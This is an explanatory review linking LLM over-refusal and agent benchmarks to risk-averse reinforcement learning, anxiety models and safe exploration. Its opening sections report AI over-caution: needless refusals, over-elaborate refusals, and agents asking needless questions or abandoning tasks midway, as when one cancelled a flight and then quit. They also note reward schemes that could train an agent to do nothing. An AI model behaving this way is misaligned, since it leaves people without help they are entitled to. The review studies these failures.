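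These results are good evidence that developers can make a model more helpful without making it less safe, but weaker evidence about over-refusal. In automatically graded responses to prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method improved helpfulness only slightly on harmless requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. The scale gives 1 to a bare refusal, 2 to safety education and 3 to a concrete alternative, so much of the gain probably came from more useful refusals rather than fewer refusals. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less serious.

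The product has a drawback when the possible harm is extreme, because it cannot fall below 0. A full answer with a 50% chance of being severely unsafe would earn 0.5 on average, more than a safe alternative worth 0.4. A developer who wants the model to avoid even small chances of catastrophe needs a larger penalty or a separate safeguard.

Other remedies also differ in whether they aim to reduce refusals or improve them. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for harmless prompts that averages a helpfulness score with a judge model's score for not refusing. The judge's scale runs from a direct answer, through a partial one, to a "shutdown" that rejects even safe neighbouring requests or scolds the user. *ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the boundary between answering and refusing where it is, and steers the model towards explanations and safer alternatives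 when it refuses. This makes correct refusals more useful, but someone whose harmless question is refused still doesn't get an answer. More explanation isn't always better, and Anthropic notes a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Agents that stop when they should act

Many language models now work as agents, using tools to send emails, edit files or book travel. An over-cautious agent might refuse a task, abandon it halfway or keep asking for permission. An agent can also be wrong to carry on, so a fair test has to include both tasks the agent should complete and tasks where it should stop.

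*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In the first task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs to act. The second has a single change that makes it wrong to act, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. The agent earns credit only if it acts in the first task and declines or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that decides at random whether to act scores at most 25%.

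The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 models got fewer than half. A needless question counts as a failure on the task where the agent should have acted, so over-caution lowers the score. But the score doesn't distinguish over-caution from recklessness, because an agent can fail a pair by failing either task. Liu and colleagues emphasise the failure of acting too soon. Asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, some agents cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported that they couldn't continue. By then, stopping was no longer safe, as with the surgical robot that stops after the first cut.

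*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 44 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services. With full instructions and guidance, the agents succeeded at 39–64% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 7–33% of safety tests. The unsafe actions show that these agents were often not cautious enough. The success rates don't measure over-caution, because an agent can fail an ordinary task through incompetence as well as caution.

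*ClawsBench* scores safety tasks in a way that is sensible for a test but could make a bad training target. Completing the job scores up to 1, doing nothing scores 0 and causing harm scores as low as −1. If a developer trained an agent on these scores while the agent still caused serious harm more often than it succeeded, it could learn to do nothing, like the delivery robot that never learned to steer.

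Escalating a decision to a human has a cost as well. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of a wrong decision, $c_w$, with the cost of a person's time, $c_\ell$. If the agent's probability of error is e, it should escalate when

$$e\,c_w > c_\ell$$

Suppose an error costs $20 and a person's time costs $2, so the agent should escalate to a person when its chance of error is above 10%. If it is wrong 5% of the time but thinks it is wrong 15% of the time, it will escalate every case. Each case then costs $2, whereas letting the agent decide would cost $1 on average. *Act or Escalate?* reports that whether a model overestimates or underestimates its accuracy depends on the model and the subject. A blanket instruction to escalate more would therefore help some agents and make others worse.

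The newest models came out after these tests, so the exact figures may be out of date. But Liu and colleagues found that a model's ability to complete tasks was only weakly related to its ability to recognise when not to act, so more capable models won't necessarily solve the problem.

### Is refusing always an option?

Developers now openly treat unhelpfulness as a problem. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and that it considers the risks of too much caution as real as the risks of harm. This doesn't show that its training gives the two equal weight, but users can hold the company to a published standard.

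The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, or hard constraints, such as one against helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic says such rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but admits that they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. In Anthropic's view, a model can always obey all of the hard constraints at once by refusing, because they restrict only its own actions and don't require it to prevent other people from causing the same harm.

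This avoids the problem of the robot with a cost limit of 0, which could break its limit even while parked. A model can always obey a rule against helping with an attack by refusing. If the rule instead required that no attack ever happen, the model might have no acceptable option, because refusing could also allow one. But Anthropic applies this argument only to the hard constraints, and accepts that refusing can conflict with the model's other values. For example, the agent that had already cancelled the flight could stop without breaking any prohibition and still leave the traveller stranded.

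Developers also disagree about what should trigger a refusal. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) says that reasoning over xAI's policy allows Grok 4 to refuse only requests with a clear intent to cause harm. OpenAI also tells its models to refuse when someone states a harmful aim. If no one does, its newer policy has the models judge whether an answer would make harm materially easier, so they can give an overview of how car thieves work but not a practical guide. The xAI approach should produce few false refusals, but people who hide their intent may get more help than they should, as o3's two answers showed. The OpenAI approach will sometimes withhold details from people with good reasons for wanting them.

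### When false refusals are worth it

Some subjects may justify many false refusals. Suppose one in a million detailed questions about modifying viruses comes from someone who could use the answer to start a pandemic, and a pandemic is a hundred million times as bad as an unhelpful reply. Refusing all million questions would then be better than answering them, even though 999,999 of the refusals would be false and the model would score terribly on a benchmark for over-refusal.

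OpenAI took "a precautionary approach" with at least one of its models, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The case for caution is strongest when the harm would be irreversible and the model can't check who is asking. It also helps the case that an attacker can reword a question many times and that a scientist who gets a refusal can often ask a colleague.

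But the argument works only if refusing prevents harm. If the attacker can find the same answer in a library, the million refusals achieve very little. If the model refuses suspicious wording but answers a polite version of the same question, the refusals mostly hurt honest users. Yuan and colleagues also warn that refusing everything remotely related to dangerous biology would block a lot of legitimate teaching and research, some of which might help prevent a pandemic. So the case for accepting false refusals is good for narrow subjects where the model's help would make a real difference, but much weaker for everything that sounds dangerous.

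### Training on a formal measure of risk

Most of this evidence concerns harm penalties, safety classifiers and written policies. Few researchers have trained language models on a formal risk-averse objective, and most of them didn't test for over-refusal.

In principle, such an objective could easily favour refusing. CVaR keeps the delivery robot in its depot because of a 1% chance of a crash, and a small chance of a very harmful answer could likewise make a model refuse.

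In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) used CVaR to train two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to continue texts in a positive or non-toxic way. They increased risk aversion gradually, as Greenberg and colleagues had done in the maze, so that the models could still learn from their successes. The risk-averse models scored better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative prompts, but the scores measured sentiment and toxicity, not usefulness. One prompt was a film review that called the film awful and its plot stupid and then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored well but wouldn't help someone write that review.

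Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose level of risk aversion the user can set. They warn that an overly conservative model can be less helpful or varied, but their main tests again measure sentiment, toxicity and harm. Results from their comparison models hint at a downside to risk aversion. On film reviews, training at α = 0.1, the more risk-averse setting, gave a score of 0.79 when averaged over the worst 80% of outputs, compared with 0.89 for training at α = 0.9, though the results varied a lot between runs. On the harm test, the more risk-averse model did better even by this broad measure, but a model that always refused would probably have done well on that test too.

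Chittepu and colleagues measured helpfulness with a reward model instead of counting refusals. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to improve the whole distribution of harm costs, with different weights on the worst outcomes. With CVaR weights, 97% of its answers were safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF, but the reward model usually scored the Safe RLHF answers higher. With weights that rise exponentially towards the worst outcomes, 96% were safe and helpfulness was about the same as under Safe RLHF. Putting nearly all the weight on a single quantile made the model less helpful and, on average, less safe. The choice of risk measure therefore matters at least as much as whether the objective is risk-averse.

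*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* provides the most direct test for too much caution, though it uses gambles rather than harmful requests. Its target is entropic risk with β = 0.01 per dollar, which values a coin flip for $100 at about $38 and a coin flip for $1 million at only about $69. The character description used to train the models includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid", and some of the tests reward taking a favourable bet.

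One model, Gemma-4-31B, answered without doing the calculation and was still over-cautious on every item designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. Models trained on worked examples often made the opposite mistake when the researchers removed the menu of options, staking their whole budget on the gamble. General ability barely changed after character training, so risk aversion about money didn't make the models broadly incapable. But all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the researchers had not intended.

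## Does risk-averse reinforcement learning explain anxious avoidance?

People can settle on the null action too. Yamamori, Robinson and Roiser (2023) point out in *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* that turning down one job interview for fear of embarrassment does little harm. But someone who turns down every interview may never have much of a career, and never learns that most interviews go better than they feared, much like the robot that stopped driving after an early crash.

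Computational psychiatrists study this kind of avoidance with reinforcement learning models. They write several models of how a person might learn and choose, fit each model's parameters to people's choices in a task, and see which model fits best. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017) argue in *Modeling Trait Anxiety* that this method forces researchers to state their assumptions precisely. It can also suggest why two groups behave differently, whereas a difference in reaction times shows only that one group is slower.

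Raymond and colleagues stress that anxiety helps animals detect danger, and that no objective rule determines when it is appropriate. But when someone gives up more through avoidance than they would accept on reflection, either their goal or their method could be at fault. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a risk-averse goal the correct solution to the wrong problem, and a biased method the wrong solution to the correct problem. The difference matters for treatment because accurate information about the odds should help someone who has them wrong, but may do little for someone who knows the odds and still finds the risk intolerable.

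### Expecting to fail later

Cars endanger pedestrians, but someone who can rely on themselves to obey traffic signals gains little safety by staying indoors. Ordinary reinforcement learning works the same way. The agent values each action on the assumption that it will choose well afterwards, so a danger it can avoid later doesn't lower the value of setting out now.

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, propose that anxious people don't make this assumption. In their model, the value of taking action a in state s is

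$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\left[(1-w)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + w \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and w is the weight on the worst action the person could take there. (Zorowitz and colleagues put w on the best action instead, so their w is 1 minus this one.)

Suppose someone is afraid of a neighbour's dog. They can walk to the corner to meet a friend, which is worth 3. From the corner they can continue into the street, then to the dog's gate, and then past the gate, where they get a bite worth −10. At every point they can go home, which is worth 0. With no discounting, being at the gate is worth (1 − w) × 0 + w × (−10) = −10w. The worst action in the street leads to the gate, so being in the street is worth −10w², and being at the corner is worth −10w³.

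| | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the gate | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| In the street | 0 | −2.5 | −8.1 |
| At the corner | 0 | −1.25 | −7.3 |
| Setting out to meet the friend | +3 | +1.75 | −4.3 |

Once w passes about 0.67, the person stays at home. Yet the model also assumes that they take the best available action at every step they reach. They would therefore always turn back before the bite, so they are avoiding their friend for fear of a mistake they wouldn't make.

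Zorowitz and colleagues found the same spread of fear in a simulated grid with one reward and one threat. With w at 0, every square except the threat had a positive value. Raising w to 0.5 made the values of squares around the threat negative, and the agent stayed further from the threat. A single false belief can therefore produce exaggerated fear, fear of harmless places and very early avoidance.

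The model also fits behavior in the balloon task, a common laboratory test. People earn money each time they pump a virtual balloon, but lose that balloon's earnings if it bursts. More anxious people tend to cash out earlier, and so does the pessimistic agent, because it calculates the value of each pump as if it might later fail to stop in time.

A 2019 experiment by Fung and colleagues provides a more revealing test. People gathered points while a virtual predator approached, and more anxious people fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. Zorowitz and colleagues explained this difference by arguing that a fast predator attacks at once, leaving no later decisions to get wrong. A general dislike of danger should have made anxious people flee earlier from both, unless everyone fled the fast predators so early that no difference could show.

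Some data from patients also support the model's prediction. *Self-Efficacy Effects on Symptom Experiences in Daily Life and Early Treatment Success* reports that anxiety patients with less initial confidence in their ability to cope were more likely to avoid things in daily life (odds ratio for confidence 0.53, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.84). However, low confidence could also be a result of years of avoidance.

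This model's equation can describe either an unusual goal or a mistaken belief, so a good fit doesn't show which is correct. Mahajan and Seymour group the model with worst-case objectives because the equation changes what the agent maximises. Zorowitz and colleagues instead treat the person as having ordinary goals but being wrong about their own future behaviour. They add that a false belief about how the world will respond would have similar effects.

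### Worry as planning for the worst

The main account that attributes anxious avoidance to an unusual goal uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst α share of outcomes. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, argue that CVaR suits animals, whose survival is often precarious, and people, who can dwell on unlikely catastrophes. On this account, an anxious person is someone with a small α.

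The account also has to specify when the person applies α, since an agent that keeps reapplying it may abandon its plans, as the delivery robot did near the end of its hundred trips. An agent that fixes its risk level at the start avoids this by adjusting α along the way to keep its later choices consistent with that level. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent with α = 0.1 has a 90% chance of collecting 2 and a 10% chance of reaching a fork. At the fork it can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. The runs that reach the fork make up the worst tenth of outcomes, and the gamble averages 0.7 there, so the agent plans to take it.

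To keep to this plan, the agent must raise α from 0.1 to 1 at the fork, because it has already had the bad luck it was guarding against. Gagne and Dayan note that this justifies a form of the gambler's fallacy, since the agent becomes bolder after bad luck and more careful after good luck.

They used a small grid to show how much the resulting behaviour can differ. Leaving on the right, the goal, gives a reward of 3, leaving on the left gives −2 and falling off the bottom gives −15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. With α at 0.18, an agent that fixed its risk level at the start always headed for the goal, even from the bottom row. An agent that reapplied α to its remaining prospects set out for the goal but turned back when it slipped. An agent with nested CVaR, which assumes that bad luck will follow bad luck, quit at once. So two people with the same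 α could differ in whether they abandon a trip at the first setback or never leave home.

Reapplying the risk level doesn't always produce more caution. Mahajan and Seymour describe early results from Sui and colleagues, who modelled the balloon task with people learning about the balloon as they pump. Within a single balloon, the agent that fixed its risk level at the start was more risk-averse than the nested agent, which reapplied it. Cashing out early is therefore not enough to show that someone keeps reassessing the risk.

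*Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry* (Gagne and Dayan, 2022) extends the account from explaining choices to explaining thoughts. A learning agent can improve its plans between actions by replaying possible events. Prioritised replay starts with the event that would improve the agent's plans the most. Mahajan and Seymour explain that Gagne and Dayan combine this method with CVaR to model worry and rumination.

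To see why the combination leads to worry, suppose that 99% of days are ordinary and 1% bring a disaster. Someone can spend an evening working out how to make ordinary days better by 1, or how to make the disaster less bad by 20. On average, planning for ordinary days gains 0.99 and planning for the disaster gains 0.2. But CVaR at level 0.05 counts only the worst 5% of outcomes, and disasters make up a fifth of those, so planning for the disaster gains 4 and planning for ordinary days gains only 0.8. A risk-averse planner will therefore think about the disaster first and return to it as long as there might be some way to make it less bad.

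On this view, worry is efficient planning for someone with an extreme goal. Sharp Lab's *worry as planning* suggests instead that people who worry may have poor control over when they plan, because they imagine threats when doing so only harms them. An efficient planner should stop thinking about a threat once they can do nothing more about it, but a person with poor control might carry on.

### Signs of risk aversion in ordinary choices

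Gagne and Dayan looked for a small α in the choices of 792 people from an earlier study. In each of 200 rounds, people chose between two options. Each option led to one of two further pairs of options with 70% probability and to the other pair with 30%. People then chose from the pair they reached and either won or didn't. The chances of winning drifted over time.

Adding risk aversion improved the fit for 40.2% of participants, many of whom had an α below 0.2. Across all participants the improvement was slight, with the average score on a measure that penalises extra parameters falling from 371.5 to 368.8 (lower is better).

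This risk aversion had gone unnoticed under standard models because it looks like slow learning or a habit of repeating the last choice. In one simulation, an option stopped paying out. A risk-neutral agent switched to the alternative on the tenth trial, while the most risk-averse agent waited until the thirteenth because it had less information about the alternative. A model without risk aversion would fit that three-trial delay as a tendency to repeat choices. Risk aversion did not explain all of the repetition, however, since the CVaR model fit worse when this tendency was removed.

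The result is decent evidence that many healthy people dislike uncertainty even when the stakes are tiny. It is much weaker evidence about anxiety, because the analysis compared models of choice and didn't test whether the people with a small α were anxious. The model also didn't separate aversion to known risks from aversion to unknown odds. The task was too simple to show when people apply their risk level, since every version of CVaR gave equivalent results.

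### Disliking the odds or getting them wrong

A risk-averse goal and a pessimistic belief can lead to the same choice. For example, the delivery robot stays in its depot if it correctly estimates the risk of a crash at 1% and uses CVaR at level 0.10. It also stays there if it is risk-neutral but overestimates the risk as 10%.

Shen and Dayan (2025) encountered this problem in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. They modelled recordings of 26 mice in a familiar arena after a new object was added. All the mice first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice soon approached with their tails exposed, visited it often and then lost interest. Five intermediate mice also became confident but didn't lose interest. Nine timid mice stayed cautious throughout.

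In the model, each mouse believes that a predator might detect it and that the danger grows the longer it stays by the object. A brave mouse starts with a low, flexible estimate of the danger. It makes longer and longer visits, and after ten of them its estimate is close to zero. A timid mouse starts with a higher, more rigid estimate and keeps its visits short, so ten visits barely change the estimate. Its caution keeps it from learning that there is no predator.

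The model reproduced the differences between the mice well. But Shen and Dayan couldn't tell whether a timid mouse had a pessimistic belief about predators or a small α, because either one could explain its behaviour. The timid mice also weren't necessarily over-cautious, since a mouse in the wild may live longer if it treats every new object as a possible ambush.

Researchers can tell people the odds and see who still avoids, and they can also ask people what they expect. In *The role of anxiety and gender in anticipation and avoidance*, adolescents said each morning what they were most worried about, how worried they were and how bad they expected it to be. Greater worry predicted that they would try to avoid the event that day, but expecting it to be worse did not. Risk aversion might explain this more easily than pessimism does, if worry reflects the worst that could happen and the expectation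 reflects what probably will. But the link between worry and avoidance was about as strong in adolescents with an anxiety diagnosis as in those without one, so that link doesn't explain what is different about a disorder.

### Reflexes that override a good plan

Someone might also avoid things without having a risk-averse goal or a false belief. Animals and people have a reflex to hold back from whatever predicts harm, even when acting would be safer. Researchers call it a Pavlovian bias, and model it by adding a term to the value of acting:

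$$\text{strength of acting} = Q(s,\text{act}) + \kappa V(s)$$

Here V(s) is the value of the situation, which is negative if the person expects harm, and κ is the strength of the reflex. The full models also add a constant for the person's general readiness to act. If acting is worth −0.2, holding back is worth −0.8 and the situation is worth −0.5, a person with no reflex acts. With κ = 1.5, the strength of acting drops to −0.95, below the −0.8 for holding back, so the person tends to freeze despite having learned that acting is better.

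Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in 58 healthy people and 43 unmedicated people with mood or anxiety disorders. Participants won points, or avoided losing them, by learning which patterns required a button press and which required doing nothing. In some blocks they knew they might get an electric shock whatever they did, though they received only four in 480 trials.

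The reflex to hold back was stronger in people with a disorder (p = 0.042). The difference was significant under threat of shock (p = 0.006) but not when participants knew they were safe (p = 0.17), which fits the idea that stress brings out a hidden vulnerability. The groups did not differ on any other parameter, including how fast they learned from punishment.

The evidence is still fairly weak. The best model had eight parameters, so one of them could easily reach p = 0.042 by chance. The model also fitted best when Mkrtchian and colleagues treated all participants as a single population. The reflex may not be specific to anxiety, since 27 of the 43 people with disorders had both generalised anxiety and major depression.

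A strong fear reflex can help an agent that has just started learning. Mahajan and colleagues simulated agents that combined ordinary learned values with a separate fear system, weighted by ω. In a grid with painful squares, raising ω to 0.5 made the agent safer but slower to reach its goal. At 0.9, the agent lost track of the goal and did badly on both safety and speed. The best compromise was to let ω rise when recent outcomes were surprising and fall as they became predictable. This agent was nearly as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and much faster. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that anxious avoidance could come from a failure to turn the fear system down, rather than from too much fear at the start.

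Mahajan and colleagues looked for such a flexible reflex in 28 healthy people wearing virtual reality headsets. Participants had to decide whether to touch a jellyfish or pull their hand away, and a wrong choice usually brought a painful shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, their choices made no difference in the first half of the experiment. A model with a flexible reflex fitted participants' choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed reflex, but simpler measures of behaviour showed no significant effect. The uncertainty also only went down, so the experiment didn't test whether the reflex grows again when the world becomes unpredictable. The researchers accept that an agent with no separate fear system could behave similarly if it gave punishments more weight.

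One way to test whether avoidance is a reflex or serves a goal is to increase what people lose by avoiding. A risk-averse person should stop once the loss is large enough. In *Stress Makes the Difference*, socially anxious people kept avoiding at the same rate even when they lost something by it, unlike people with low anxiety. This looks more like a reflex than a trade-off, but a very risk-averse person might have considered the loss worth accepting.

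### Do losses teach faster or just hurt more?

Someone who learns faster from losses than from gains will also look risk-averse. Take a gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability. If a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each good result and a fifth of the way towards each bad one, the estimate settles around the value where the two pulls balance:

$$0.1\,(1 - V) = 0.2\,(V + 1)$$

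The solution is V = −1/3, so the learner would turn down a fair gamble. Mahajan and Seymour report that Niv and colleagues found that more risk-averse people learned faster from disappointments. Their risk aversion may be a product of how they learn rather than a separate goal. An experimenter could check this by telling people the odds, so that they have nothing to learn.

Yamamori and colleagues built a task that separately measures how fast people learn from punishment and how much the punishment matters to them. In each of 200 rounds, people chose between a safe option and one that paid out more often but sometimes played a scream. The odds kept changing, and people had to learn them from experience. The researchers ran the task with 369 people and then repeated it with 629 others.

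People who felt more anxious during the task chose the safe option more often and earned less, mainly because they gave punishment more weight relative to reward. They learned about punishment more slowly. Simulations in an abstract published by MathPsych also suggest that avoidance depends more on the weight people give to punishment than on how fast they learn about it.

However, other studies have linked anxiety to faster learning from punishment. The findings may conflict because anxiety takes different forms. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, describe a study in which people whose anxiety mainly took the form of worry learned more from threats than from safety, while people with mainly physical symptoms did the opposite.

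Giving losses more weight also differs from CVaR, because it makes every loss count more, common or rare, whereas CVaR counts only the worst outcomes. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* adds another possibility, that waiting for a bad outcome is unpleasant in itself. Someone might turn down a coin flip for $100 because they dread the wait, not because of the odds. If so, they should be more willing to take the bet when the result comes immediately.

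### Small effects and missing symptoms

Even where the results of Yamamori and colleagues held up, the effects were small. The rank correlation between feeling anxious and choosing the risky option was −0.074 in the first group and −0.075 in the second. That is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.13, so anxiety during the task explained less than 2% of the variation in choices. The weight on punishment also no longer explained the link between anxiety and avoidance once the researchers allowed for how unpleasant participants found the scream, which participants had set to a volume of their choice.

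The larger problem is that these measures don't correlate with symptoms. People with more symptoms of anxiety or depression felt more anxious during the task, but they didn't avoid more. In the first group, people who said they generally avoid unpleasant feelings took the risky option slightly less often, but the second group didn't show this effect. Mkrtchian and colleagues found no reliable link between the strength of the reflex and how anxious people said they were, even though their two groups differed. *Decomposing Intolerance of Uncertainty* found no association between difficulty tolerating uncertainty and emotional decision-making in a community sample.

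This could be because only 16% of the first group and 20% of the second in Yamamori and colleagues' study had clinically relevant anxiety. A scream through headphones may also be too mild to provoke the kind of avoidance that keeps someone at home. But a model of anxious avoidance should eventually predict who avoids things in real life, and so far a questionnaire about people's confidence in coping has predicted this better than most of the fitted parameters.

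Some parameters are fairly stable. When 57 people repeated the task at least ten days later, reliability was between 0.4 and 0.77 for most measures. The speed of learning from punishment was the exception, with a correlation of −0.45 between the two sessions. Ten days is too short to show whether a parameter changes as a person's anxiety gets better or worse.

### What exposure therapy should do

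In exposure therapy, a person repeatedly faces what they fear without suffering the harm they expect. Each explanation of avoidance implies a different account of how the therapy works.

A person who is pessimistic about their own future choices needs to learn that they can cope, but this may not be enough. Zorowitz and colleagues point out that exaggerated fears of earlier situations can outlast the belief that produced them, because the person has to relearn the value of each situation. Suppose therapy lowers w from 0.9 to 0 for the person who feared the dog. Their stored value for setting out is still −4.3, while the correct value is 3. If each walk to the corner closes a tenth of the remaining gap, they need nine walks before setting out looks better than staying in. They won't want to take any of those walks, so a therapist has to encourage them.

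If the person has a risk-averse goal, exposure can change their estimate of the danger but doesn't change α. They would need many more harmless exposures than a risk-neutral person, just as the delivery robot needed more test drives at a smaller α. Even perfect knowledge of the odds might not persuade them to stop avoiding the situation. A therapist could look for patients who learn to estimate the odds accurately but still avoid it.

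If a reflex causes the avoidance, the person needs practice at acting while afraid. Mkrtchian and colleagues think this may be why exposure seems to work better when therapists combine it with training to overcome avoidance. They suggest that people could practise on a phone, with tasks where they have to act to prevent a loss. Mahajan and colleagues would instead help patients distinguish what they can control from what they can't, so that the reflex fades when it isn't needed. Neither group has tested its suggestion on patients.

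The existing evidence is mostly about how fear fades and returns. In the simplest learning rule, each harmless exposure moves the expected harm closer to zero, until the fear is gone. But as Yamamori and Robinson explain, fear sometimes comes back after successful therapy. The usual explanation is that exposure creates a new memory of safety, which competes with the old memory of danger instead of replacing it. In one study, fear was more likely to return in people who tended to form new safety memories than in people who revised the old memory. In rodents, reducing the danger gradually led to more revision and less return of fear than stopping it abruptly. Post-traumatic stress disorder doesn't fit this pattern, since patients who re-experienced their trauma more were less inclined to form new safety memories.

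All of these findings can be explained without an unusual attitude to risk. For example, a person with ordinary goals could relapse because an old memory resurfaced. The pessimism account has slightly more direct support. Zorowitz and colleagues cite research in which patients with various anxiety disorders improved more when they came to feel more in control of threats. But this is a correlation, and patients may also feel more in control because they are getting better.

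## Can an agent explore optimistically and still act cautiously?

A learning agent can explore optimistically and still act cautiously if its designers give it different estimates for different decisions. It uses optimistic estimates to decide what is worth learning about, and pessimistic estimates to decide what it may try or which policy to keep at the end. An agent that used pessimistic estimates for everything would stop learning, because it would never test the options it underrates.

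Suppose the delivery robot must keep its chance of a crash below 1% per trip. A new footpath could return anything from −2 to +9, with a crash risk of at most 0.5%. The footpath is worse than staying in the depot if judged by its lowest plausible return, but worth trying if judged by its highest, and even the highest estimate of its crash risk is within the limit. A new road could return +12, but its crash risk is between 0.1% and 10%.

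If the robot is optimistic only about reward, it takes the footpath until other evidence brings the road's highest plausible risk below 1%. If it is also optimistic about danger while it learns, it treats the road's risk as 0.1% and takes the road. It learns more this way, but it will break the limit if the true risk is 10%. Optimism about danger therefore suits only tasks where everyone can recover from the agent's mistakes.

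### Expanding the safe set

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the template for most methods that keep every trial safe. SafeOpt searches for the best value of a setting, such as the strength of electrical stimulation for a patient's spinal cord, and every value it tries must meet a minimum safety score, h.

SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is already known to be safe. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x. These produce a lower and an upper bound:

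$$\ell(x) = m(x) - \beta\sigma(x), \qquad u(x) = m(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$$

A larger β makes the bounds wider and more reliable. *Better safe than sorry* (2016) uses β = 3. SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast safety can change between neighbouring settings. If x has safety to spare, settings close to x must be safe too, so the new safe set is

$$S_t = \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h \text{ for some } x \in S_{t-1}\}$$

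Inside this set, SafeOpt looks for expanders and maximisers. An expander is a safe setting that would certify new ones if its true safety were as high as its upper bound. A maximiser is a safe setting that could still turn out to have the highest reward. SafeOpt tests whichever of these has the widest interval between its bounds. So upper bounds determine what is worth testing, while lower bounds determine what the program may test. (The original method uses one function for both reward and safety. Later versions, like the one in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), keep them separate.)

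The delivery robot's choice of speed for the footpath, in whole kilometres per hour, shows how expansion works. Safety is the distance left in front of the robot after it brakes for an obstacle, and this distance must be at least 0. The engineers are sure that each extra kilometre per hour changes the distance by at most 0.5 metres, and that a test measures it to within 0.1 metres. They have measured 1.3 metres at 2 km/h. The table shows the range of possible distances at each speed, in metres.

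| Speed | At the start | After testing 4 km/h | After testing 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 3 km/h | 0.7 to 1.9 | 0.7 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 1.4 |
| 4 km/h | 0.2 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 5 km/h | −0.3 to 2.9 | 0.2 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 6 km/h | −0.8 to 3.4 | −0.3 to 1.9 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

At the start, the robot can certify speeds up to 4 km/h. Both 3 and 4 are expanders, and 4 has the wider range, so the robot tests 4 and measures 0.8 metres. It can then certify 5 km/h, since 0.7 − 0.5 is above 0.

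In the second round, 5 km/h is the only expander left, because even the highest plausible values at the slower speeds wouldn't certify 6 km/h as safe. The robot tests 5 km/h and measures 0.5 metres. The true distance could be as low as 0.4 metres, so 6 km/h stays off limits because it might still end in a collision.

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) explains that a later version, StageOpt, stops expanding when no expander has a range wider than a tolerance ε. It then looks for the highest reward inside the safe set. With ε = 0.2, the robot stops here and chooses among speeds up to 5 km/h. With a smaller ε, it would repeat the test at 5. If the true distance there is 0.55 metres and the measurement errors average out, the robot will eventually certify 6, but if the true distance is 0.45, testing at 5 will never certify 6, even if 6 is safe.

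This limits SafeOpt's guarantee. Sui and colleagues prove that it converges to the best setting it can reach under the safety constraint, which may be worse than the best safe setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines the reachable region by starting from the known safe setting and repeatedly adding every setting that can be certified as safe from those already included, until there are none left to add.

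The safety guarantee holds with high probability if the starting point is safe and the function is as smooth as the engineers assumed. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that some popular variants drop the Lipschitz constant when they compute the safe set. The safety of those variants depends entirely on the Gaussian process's bounds being correct.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses one such program, a modified SafeOpt, to tune the controller of a small flying robot. Like the delivery robot testing its speeds, the program explores mostly at the edge of the safe set, because the most uncertain settings are usually there.

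### Certifying only what the task needs

SafeOpt can waste a lot of effort on safe settings that perform poorly. If parcels start falling off at 5 km/h, the robot has no reason to test whether 6 km/h is safe.

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) describes a method called GoOSE that avoids this. An ordinary optimiser, which ignores safety, suggests the next setting to test. If GoOSE has already certified that setting as safe, it tests it. Otherwise, it tests only those certified settings that could help determine whether the suggested one is safe. If the optimiser suggests 4 km/h, which the robot can certify from the start, GoOSE tests it and never needs to investigate 5 or 6.

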